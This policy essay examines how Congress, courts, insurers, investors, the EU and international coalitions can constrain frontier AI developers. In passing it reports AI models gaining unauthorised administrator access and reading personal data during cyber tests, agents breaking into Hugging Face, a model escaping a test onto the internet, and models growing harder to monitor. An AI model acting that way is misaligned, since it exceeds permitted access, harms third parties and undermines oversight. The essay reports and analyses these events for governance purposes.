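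Waiting periods cause longer delays in the same model. Anthropic has promised, as an experiment, not to use each new frontier model for research on stronger models during its first 14 days. Lifland estimates that continuing this throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that superintelligence would arrive 37 days later with a 14-day wait and 126 days later with a 60-day wait. Researchers lose little because they can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

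All these figures depend on one uncertain model of AI progress. If it is roughly right, the shortest wait Amodei proposes would gain about four months, much less than the year or two he hopes for. To reach that, the agency would have to use its power to extend the wait.

Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). The delay may have reassured investors about accidents, or they may have thought it too short to matter. Outsiders also have only Anthropic's word for what it would have done in November without the delay. The evaluators Anthropic has let in could check this and publish the answer, if their agreement with the company allows it.

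### A test for regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argued it would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small models that businesses adapt for themselves, VandeHei and Allen report.

Sacks is right about fixed costs, but how much they matter depends on whom the law covers. Amodei's outline is aimed mainly at frontier models. If Congress used something like California's revenue threshold, most start-ups would be exempt. The risk would fall on companies just above the threshold, which might face large new costs as they began to threaten the leaders. Congress could reduce this problem by charging each developer for inspections in proportion to its revenue. Exempting small companies also has a drawback, because people can strip the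 safeguards from a small model they can download.

Three questions help distinguish regulatory capture from public benefit: who bears the costs, who enforces the rule, and whether it also constrains the companies that asked for it. The table applies these questions to earlier proposals and to Amodei's.

| Rule and its supporters in the industry | Who bears the costs | Who enforces it | Does it constrain its supporters? |
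|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year freeze on state AI laws (2025), backed by large technology companies | People whom state laws would have protected | Courts, against the states | No |
| White House accord (2026), signed by six companies | The signatories, as far as they choose | The companies' boards and auditors | Only while they want it to |
| Illinois audit law (2026), endorsed by OpenAI | Developers with revenue above $500 million | The state | Yes, OpenAI must pay for an annual audit |
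| Amodei's outline (2026) | Mainly frontier developers | A government agency that could block a model | Yes, if the final law keeps that power |

Amodei's outline does fairly well. A 60-day wait would delay Anthropic more than four times as long as its current experiment does. In passages Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei also says that federal law should mainly set a minimum that states can exceed, and that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company that wanted only to shield itself would be more likely to ask for the opposite.

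Enforcement is the weaker point. Amodei compares evaluators inside AI companies with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties. Anthropic invited its current evaluators. A law could give them a right to stay and require them to report to an agency, but the agency would still need staff who did not expect to work for Anthropic later.

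The three questions are most useful for judging amendments, because a company can endorse a strict principle and then have its lobbyists weaken the definitions. For Amodei's plan, the important details would be how much stronger a model must be before the waiting period applies, who chooses and pays the evaluators, and whether the law covers models developers build for the armed forces.

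## Courts, insurers and investors

Amodei's plan depends on Congress, but courts, insurers and investors can pressure developers under existing laws. A court can order a company to pay for harm and hand over its records. An insurer can charge a careless company more or refuse to cover it, and investors can demand information before investing. These pressures work best against harm the company expects to pay for.

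### A suit over a teenager's death

Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Rabieh, Lebanon, died by suicide after using ChatGPT. His father says in KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* that the chatbot led Mathias to believe that someone with his character was bound to suffer. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group, announced in October that it had sued OpenAI for negligence over the death. The case is one of 33 coordinated suits against the company, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

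A civil suit begins with a complaint, a public document in which the plaintiff describes the harm and the laws the company allegedly broke. The Habib family can quote Mathias's conversations, but it cannot quote OpenAI's internal tests or warnings without a source inside the company.

The company can then ask the judge to dismiss the case, as OpenAI has done in a Florida suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's argument that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. If a judge accepts such an argument early, the company may never have to disclose its files.

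If the case continues, discovery begins. Each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question its witnesses under oath. Trade secrets are not exempt, but a company can ask for a protective order, which limits who may see a document and forbids them to use it outside the case. The family's lawyers might read a damning safety report that they cannot show to a journalist or a legislator.

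The public usually gets to see evidence when one side files it to support an argument or presents it at trial, because judges need a good reason to seal court records. A settlement can end the case before that happens. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI and Google in 2024 after the death of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims go ahead, including claims that the chatbot was a defective product. The companies settled in January 2026 without disclosing what they would pay.

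The Habib suit was still pending in early December 2026, and no court had ordered OpenAI to pay the family anything.

### $1.5 billion for pirated books

Three authors sued Anthropic in August 2024 for copying their books to train Claude. Discovery helped their lawyers find out where the copies had come from, and Judge William Alsup wrote in a public ruling in June 2025 that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. He held that training a model on books was fair use, which copyright law allows, but that this did not excuse Anthropic for building a permanent library from pirated copies.

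He then let the three authors sue on behalf of everyone who owned the rights to the pirated books, about 480,000 works in all. American copyright law sets damages of $750 to $150,000 per work, and owners do not have to prove financial loss. Anthropic therefore faced damages of $360 million to $72 billion. In September 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, and to destroy the pirated files. The court gave preliminary approval that month, and the last instalment is due in September 2027.

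The public knows these terms because a judge has to approve a settlement that binds people who never took part in the case. But the settlement cancelled a trial at which Anthropic's executives might have had to explain their decisions in open court.

The $1.5 billion settlement equals about eight days of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives as $16.8 billion. The plaintiffs had leverage because a jury could in theory have awarded them $72 billion. No comparable law sets damages for each violation for people put at risk by a badly tested model. The settlement also left Anthropic free to keep its models and to train new ones on books it buys.

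### Why lawsuits usually come late

A private plaintiff generally has to show an injury that has happened or is about to happen. This excludes most people who fear that an unreleased model will cause a catastrophe. After an injury, the plaintiff still has to prove that the company caused it, which is difficult when the victim had other troubles or when a criminal used the model.

State attorneys general have more freedom, because they can usually sue over misleading claims without finding an injured client. Eight of them sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and Florida had done so in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety. Iowa adds a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. If that claim succeeds, consumer law could restrain work inside a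 laboratory as well as products on sale. But the states rely on OpenAI's admissions about the attack on Hugging Face, so even these suits followed an incident.

A large judgment for one family can still prevent later harm, because it gives every developer a reason to fix the same fault before another family sues.

### How insurers price risk

Suppose a company has a 1% chance a year of an AI failure that costs $10 million. Its expected loss is $100,000 a year, and an insurer might charge $130,000 to cover its own expenses and earn a profit. If the company halves its risk by taking the precautions needed to pass an audit, its expected loss falls to $50,000 and its premium might fall to $65,000. The company then has a reason to take those precautions if they cost less than the $65,000 a year it would save.

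This works without a regulator, but only if the insurer can see enough of the company's operations to tell whether it is careful, and only if companies' failures are independent. If all 1,000 companies use the same model, one fault could hit them all in the same week.

| | Failures happen separately | One fault hits everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Total premiums per year | $130 million | $130 million |
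| Average claims per year | $100 million | $100 million |
| Claims in a typical year | About $100 million | None |
| Claims in the worst year out of 100 | About $180 million | $10 billion |

The average is the same in both columns, but in the second the insurer would need 77 years of premiums to pay for one bad year. An executive at Aon, a large insurance broker, made this point to the Financial Times in November 2025, saying that insurers could pay a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of losses from one developer's mistake.

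### Exclusions and new policies

Most business insurance policies were written without AI in mind and do not mention it. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a report that found the market split, with no clear standard, and warned that policies that do not mention AI could lead to disputed claims. Insurers have started to exclude AI explicitly. Verisk, which drafts standard wording that many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. In August, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported that insurers appeared to be preparing to exclude more AI risk. By November, exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026).

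The head of Marsh, another large broker, warned that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Brokers earn money by arranging cover, so he has a financial interest, but the worry is reasonable because it is hard to say which losses AI caused when it helps to write an email, screen a job applicant and set a price.

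A few insurers have instead begun to cover AI risks. In 2025 underwriters at Lloyd's of London began to offer a policy, designed by the start-up Armilla, that pays when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Another start-up, AIUC, sells cover for AI agents together with a safety standard and audits. These policies come closest to the mechanism in the example, but they mainly concern businesses that sell or use AI products, not the training of frontier models.

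Insurance exclusions have an uncertain effect on safety. A hospital that cannot insure a diagnostic tool may decline to buy it, which puts pressure on the developer. But if the hospital buys the tool anyway, no insurer has a reason to inspect it.

Frontier AI developers have little insurance compared with what they might owe. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of insurance for AI risks, though one of its sources put the figure much lower. Even $300 million is only a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay over the pirated books. Anthropic warned investors that losses from a catastrophe might exceed the capacity of any one insurer and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

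Insurers therefore price the largest dangers worst. Suppose a developer with $200 billion in assets and a $1 billion policy has a 1% chance a year of causing $2 trillion of harm. The expected harm to the world is $20 billion a year. The developer can lose no more than it owns, so its expected loss is about $2 billion a year, and the insurer's is $10 million. Neither has a financial reason to spend close to $20 billion a year on prevention. The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power. Since 1957 it has required reactor operators to carry insurance while limiting their liability, and operators now also share large losses through a common pool. An equivalent for AI would need a new law.

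### What developers must tell investors

A company that sells shares to the American public must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), usually on Form S-1. The statement must describe the company's business, finances, important lawsuits and main risks. Investors who lose money can sue if the statement is false or omits a fact the company had to disclose, and they do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

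Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts more than 90 pages of risks, about a third of the document. Anthropic warned that its models' capabilities could advance faster than it could develop safety measures for them. It also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One model found a password and used it to gain administrator access, then changed settings and read someone's personal information.

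Securities law encourages this kind of detail, because courts have held that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened. Anyone can read an S-1, whereas incident reports under California's SB 53 go to state officials. The duty to disclose continues after the sale, through quarterly and annual reports.

Disclosure to investors is limited by materiality. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important, and for uncertain events courts weigh the probability against the likely effect on the company. A danger to the public counts if it could lead to lawsuits, fines or lost customers. Harm that would never cost the company money may not count. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that Anthropic wrote little about the risks to everyone else, and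 calls for a second kind of prospectus.

Long warnings also protect the company, since investors who have read that AI might cause a catastrophe can hardly complain later that they weren't told. Mills calls the warnings the wildest in the history of such filings, but Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger. Both can be right, because the warnings are extraordinary for a prospectus but mild for a company whose chief executive, Nolan reports, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%.

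### Investors who profit from speed

Investors could refuse to buy shares in a company whose safety plans worry them, but so far they have bought them. SpaceX, which owns xAI, filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in May. SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, warned buyers about the company's valuation, transparency and governance, according to Law360's *Activist Warns SpaceX Investors Over Valuation, Governance*. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the SEC to delay the IPO because of "troubling gaps" in the company's books (Law360's *Warren Asks SEC To Delay SpaceX IPO Over 'Troubling' Risks*). SpaceX raised a record $75 billion in June. Anthropic broke that record in November with $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*.

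Shareholders can also vote, but their votes are usually only advisory. In 2024 a proposal that Apple report on its use of AI won 37.5% of the vote and failed. At Anthropic, a company that the founders control holds a single share carrying 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders. An independent trust generally elects most of the board. Other investors therefore cannot use their votes to impose either more caution or more speed against the founders' wishes.

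Some investors have a financial reason to want caution. Suppose a pension fund has 1% of its money in an AI developer and 99% in the rest of the economy. Racing has a 95% chance of doubling the developer's value and a 5% chance of causing a disaster that destroys the developer and 30% of everything else. The fund would lose about 0.6% of its money on average, while someone who owned only the developer would expect to gain 90%. But the people who control developers usually have much of their wealth in them. A fund that sells its shares in protest gives up its votes, and the company keeps the money it has already raised.

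### Military work and state secrets

People harmed by military AI face extra obstacles in court. The US government can be sued only where it has consented, and it has not consented to claims arising in a foreign country or from combat in wartime. Its suppliers have a defence that the Supreme Court recognised in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A contractor is not liable for a faulty design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned of any dangers it knew about that the government did not. A developer that sells the Pentagon an ordinary commercial model might struggle to use this defence, because the government did not specify the design.

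The government can also claim that evidence would reveal state secrets. In *Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan*, five men accused a Boeing subsidiary of helping the CIA fly them to places where they were tortured. The government intervened, and in 2010 a federal appeals court voted six to five to dismiss the case before discovery began.

Judges have sometimes accepted secrecy claims without looking at the evidence. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold its report on a bomber crash from the widows of three civilians killed in it. The report, which became public decades later, described maintenance failures and contained little about the secret equipment on board.

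This secrecy also applies to investors, because SEC rules let companies leave classified information out of their filings. Shareholders may learn how much a developer's military contract is worth without learning what the model does.

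## Other countries and international bodies

Foreign governments do not have to respect American state secrets, and they can restrict an American developer without permission from Congress or a US court. Most have no leading AI company to protect, so they have less reason than the US government to put the industry's interests first. But they depend on technology that others control. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to UN figures cited in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

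### Suppliers and customers

A country that supplies a scarce input can stop AI developers from expanding, which gives it more power over them than a customer country that can only withhold its own payments. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits on advanced chips, so chipmakers could not buy them elsewhere if the Netherlands banned their export. If Portugal banned an American chatbot, the developer would lose a small part of its revenue. It might lose nothing at first if it was short of computing power, because it could use the capacity that had served Portugal for other customers.

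| What a state can withhold | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Access to its market | European Union | Developers can sell elsewhere or release a model there later |
| Chip-making machines | Netherlands | They contain American parts, and a ban takes years to have its full effect |
| Advanced chips and memory | Taiwan, South Korea | Both rely on the United States for defence |
| Minerals | Chile | Other countries can increase production |
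| Energy and sites for data centres | Gulf states | Developers can build elsewhere |
| Skilled staff | India | Engineers choose where to work |
| Data | Any country | Developers have already copied much of it |
| Diplomatic support | Any country | A great power can ignore a lost vote |

The best evidence that a supplier can change American policy comes from China. It has leading AI companies, but it also refines most of the world's rare earths, metals used in electronics and magnets. In October 2025, China announced broad limits on exporting them. Within weeks, the United States suspended, for a year, a rule that extended its export controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and China suspended its new limits. But China was seeking relief for its own companies, and no country has yet used a scarce input to demand safer AI.

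The Netherlands would find it hard to restrict exports of ASML's chipmaking machines against Washington's wishes. The most advanced machines use light sources made in California, and the United States claims authority over foreign goods that contain its technology. So far the Dutch have mostly used their export controls as Washington wanted, to keep advanced machines out of China. A ban would also leave existing chips working, and it would disrupt the supply of chips for phones and hospital equipment, which are made with the same machines.

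### How EU law reaches American developers

Most frontier AI is developed outside the European Union, but the EU is a very large market for it. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Developers must document their models, summarise their training data and follow a policy on copyright, and those outside the EU must appoint a representative there. Developers of models that pose systemic risks must also test for and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

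Suppose a developer earns $50 billion a year, a fifth of it in the EU. The maximum fine for most violations is 3% of turnover, or $1.5 billion, while exclusion from the EU market would cost it $10 billion in revenue every year. It would therefore readily pay for $100 million of extra testing. But it might leave, or at least threaten to, if the EU demanded a delay long enough for a rival to take the lead worldwide.

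Some European rules protect people elsewhere because a developer cannot easily apply them in Europe alone. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called this the Brussels Effect. A company can label AI-generated images only for Europeans, or delay a product's release there, as Google did for almost four months with its Bard chatbot in 2023. But it cannot protect a model's weights from theft in Europe while leaving them exposed in California. Rules on security, training and testing are therefore more likely to take effect worldwide than rules on how a product looks to its users.

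Other governments could also copy the Act, but Chatham House finds that this has not yet happened widely. Many that might have done so have turned away from strict regulation or sought closer relations with the United States or China.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office can now order developers to make changes (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*), but it began by asking for documents. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the first formal requests to 24 August, three weeks after the powers took effect. More than 30 providers received requests, some about safety and some about copyright, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026). Companies that give misleading answers risk a fine.

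The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face had already embarrassed the EU. Brando Benifei, the member of the European Parliament who helped steer the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company's blog post. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

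The Commission then questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that by late November it had also asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. With these questions, the Commission inquired further into company secrets than any campaign group could. By early December it had not publicly fined anyone or restricted a model.

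*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts question how far the EU AI Act's powers extend when a model escapes from a test. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but this exclusion doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions". OpenAI's case could therefore depend on whether an accidental escape onto the internet counts as a real-world test. If it doesn't, a developer could keep its most dangerous model for internal use and stay largely outside the Act, even while selling other models to Europeans.

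Verification is another weakness. In an open letter that Uuk describes, several civil-society groups and researchers point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. Chatham House contrasts the €1 billion the EU set aside to implement and enforce the Act with the $527 billion that the largest cloud companies were expected to invest in 2026. A regulator needs its own engineers and computers, though it does not need to match that spending.

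### What Europe postponed

In summer 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those that help employers choose between job applicants. The rules for stand-alone systems will apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2028 instead of August 2027. But the amending law kept the main duties on general-purpose models and added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent.

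Chatham House attributes the EU's shift from safety towards competitiveness to industry pressure, fear of an American backlash and worries about growth. It says the digital industry spent $175 million on lobbying in Brussels in 2025, up more than 50% from four years earlier. The fear of a backlash was reasonable, since in August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and chip export limits against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies.

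National governments have been slow as well. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 EU member states had told the Commission who their main contact for enforcement would be. The delay matters little for frontier models, which the AI Office supervises directly, but businesses that use high-risk systems will mostly answer to national authorities.

European customers have also learned that the supplier can cut them off. When the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models in June, Europeans lost access for almost three weeks, though they had broken no rules. Tanner and colleagues report that many governments have since sought reassurance that they will keep access to American models. Governments seeking that reassurance are in a poor position to threaten a ban.

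### Can swing states broker an agreement?

Tran is more hopeful about "technological swing states", countries with advanced technology and ties to both the United States and China. Neither great power can verify what the other says about its AI. A third country that both trust could gain influence by inspecting or certifying their AI, or by translating between their rules.

Tran's three example countries have different things to trade. South Korea makes more than 60% of the world's memory chips, which AI systems need in large quantities. Singapore offers audits and certificates that companies from rival countries accept, along with data centres and undersea cables that carry much of South-East Asia's traffic. India has software engineers and can help win over developing countries, as it did in 2023 when it used its G20 presidency to put development at the centre of AI talks.

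Each country mostly wants benefits for itself in return. South Korea sold more than half of its chip exports to China in 2024, and it used its importance to Washington to obtain waivers for its factories in China. That gain was fragile, because in 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would end the open-ended waivers and later replaced them with yearly approvals. Tran also counts South Korea's favoured status under an American rule on chip exports as partial protection, but the administration had rescinded that rule by the time the paper appeared.

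Suppliers may prefer separate deals even when a joint refusal would gain them more. Suppose three suppliers would all have to refuse to sell before Washington accepted limits on its developers. Each values success at 10 and a private deal with Washington at 6. A supplier that refuses while another gives in suffers retaliation, which it values at −2. Refusing is therefore worthwhile only if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that both others will refuse too. If the others decide independently and are equally reliable, each must be at least 82% likely to refuse. Washington can break the coalition by making one supplier a good enough offer, and in a larger coalition each member would have to be even more reliable.

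The United States and China are already recruiting other countries to AI groups that they lead. The American group, Pax Silica, aims to secure supplies of chips, minerals and AI, and had 24 signatories by June 2026. Germany, the Netherlands and the EU joined that month. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization, though participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise saw few clear commitments in it and no Western members. Members of either group can expect investment or technology, and neither group asks its leader to slow AI development.

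Tran acknowledges that swing states "lack coercive authority to impose system-wide rules". Brokers can help two sides that distrust each other reach an agreement, but only if both already want one. According to Chatham House, China will not accept outside access to confidential model weights. It would be more realistic for Singapore to start by certifying something less sensitive, such as whether companies on both sides report accidents in the same way.

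### The UN bodies and the India summit

A 2024 UN report found that 118 countries were party to none of the major international AI initiatives and only seven were party to all of them, according to Global Issues' *International community to lay foundations for urgently needed AI governance* (2025). To include every country, the UN then set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to gather evidence and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance to discuss it. India's AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, was part of a separate series of summits that began in Britain in 2023.

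| Body | Who takes part | Role of civil society | Result so far | Position of the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts from all regions | Individuals can serve as experts | A first report, without policy recommendations | Voted against the list of members |
| UN Global Dialogue, July 2026 | All 193 member states, companies, researchers and campaigners | Written submissions and speeches | Discussion, with a second session due in May 2027 | Sent a White House adviser |
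| India summit, February 2026 | Governments, companies, researchers and campaigners | Speeches and side events | A voluntary declaration | Signed, but rejected global governance of AI |

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa lead the scientific panel. Its first report warned that policymakers need evidence, but that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. Bengio and Ressa chose not to recommend policies, to avoid politicising the panel's work. This makes its findings harder to dismiss but leaves governments to decide how to act on them.

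Before the Dialogue, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with skills and infrastructure) first, while most other groups put safety first. But governments alone decide what the UN adopts, which fits the pattern Natorski found elsewhere. Tanner and colleagues also describe easier access for companies. In June AI executives had lunch with the G7 leaders, and in July a new UN-backed commission seated the heads of Nvidia and Amazon beside presidents and prime ministers.

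Nearly 90 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed the New Delhi declaration. The United States had refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration a year earlier. The New Delhi text concentrated on access, skills and economic growth. Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, said at the New Delhi summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI, but the United States could still sign the declaration because its commitments were voluntary.

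### Convergence in 1,041 documents

A study from the Bennett School of Public Policy in Cambridge finds more agreement than this history suggests. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turbov, 2026) describes the study's analysis of 1,041 policy documents produced over a decade by bodies including the UN, NATO, the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). The researchers found that these bodies had similar priorities, including accountability for algorithms, data protection, help for workers and cooperation on security. They had expected the rivalry between the United States and China to have split the bodies.

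Turbov argues that different rules can serve the same purpose, an idea he calls functional equivalence. On transparency, for example, the Asia-Pacific forum APEC relies on officials to approve a system before it is used, while ASEAN wants citizens to know when AI affects a decision about them. The African Union wants explanations that make sense in local cultures, and the G20 relies on shared principles. In Turbov's view, all four approaches let people examine, contest and correct decisions, so countries can cooperate without adopting identical laws.

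A policy may include a promise that people can contest a decision, but only a study of actual complaints would show whether anyone gets a decision changed. Telling people that a machine refused them a loan does not give them a right of appeal, so two frameworks that both use the word "transparency" may leave a rejected applicant in very different positions.

The method may also overstate agreement. Many of these bodies decide by consensus, so before publishing a text their members remove whatever they cannot all accept. Their texts will look harmonious together even if the negotiations were bitter. Turbov's list of priorities also includes no limit on training powerful models or using them internally, where developers and governments would have to give up the most.

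Internationally agreed wording can still be useful later. The OECD's AI principles are not binding, but the EU based the AI Act's legal definition of an AI system closely on the OECD's. A legislature can turn agreed wording into a legal duty faster than it can write one from scratch, provided it has the votes and someone to enforce it. Turbov is also right that whoever hosts a meeting can influence its agenda.

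### A coalition without Washington and Beijing

In September 2026, leaders from 20 countries and the President of the European Commission published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They called for mandatory testing before release, shared reporting of serious incidents, and sufficient access for independent evaluators. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, "enable verification", and convene states when AI reaches certain capabilities.

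The original signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and the Netherlands. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan, India and South Korea were not among them. Of the countries that tightly control chip production, only the Netherlands signed. The next day Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026).

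Canada has proposed a more specific institution, a Technology Stability Board. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, once chaired. On 3 December, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, was still saying that governments needed to set up a global board soon (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*). Canada has chosen targeted laws over a comprehensive AI act, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook*. It therefore has less to enforce than the EU.

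A coalition of countries could act without the two AI powers by making the same tests a condition of entering their markets. Developers would be tested once rather than separately in each country, and small countries could share inspectors they could not afford alone. The Montreal Protocol set a precedent by barring members from importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty, so producers in those countries lost customers. A similar rule for AI could exclude models whose developers refused inspection.

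Unlike the Montreal Protocol, which included the United States from the start, such a coalition would probably face American retaliation. Members would also deny their own businesses some of the best models, while people could still download open Chinese ones. The coalition could plausibly obtain better testing and incident reports, since these cost developers little compared with losing a market. But it could not stop an American company from training a model at home and using it only for its own research.

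European leaders hope that American politics will make the choice less stark. After the Democrats' victory in November, the EU renewed its push for a global pact, and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen saw a chance to work with Congress. The American president still conducts foreign policy, but a federal law with testing rules close to Europe's would achieve much of what a treaty could.

Military AI is much harder for a coalition to influence. The AI Act exempts purely military systems, and Europe can't use access to its market as leverage over a model that an American company supplies only to the Pentagon. Foreign pressure on the developer could also backfire. In June Trump ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products, according to Tanner and colleagues. A developer that promised Europe to keep its models out of autonomous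 weapons could be replaced, as Anthropic was.

Allies can also withhold bases and intelligence from the US military. CNN reported in November 2025 that Britain had stopped sharing some intelligence about suspected drug boats in the Caribbean because it thought American strikes on them were illegal, but the strikes continued.

Other countries have more control over the military AI systems they buy and operate together. NATO bought an AI targeting and planning system from the American company Palantir in 2025. Because the alliance decides by consensus, the same rule that lets Russia and the United States obstruct a weapons treaty, any member could insist that a person approve each attack planned with a shared system. But governments that rely on American protection against Russia have strong reasons not to use this power.
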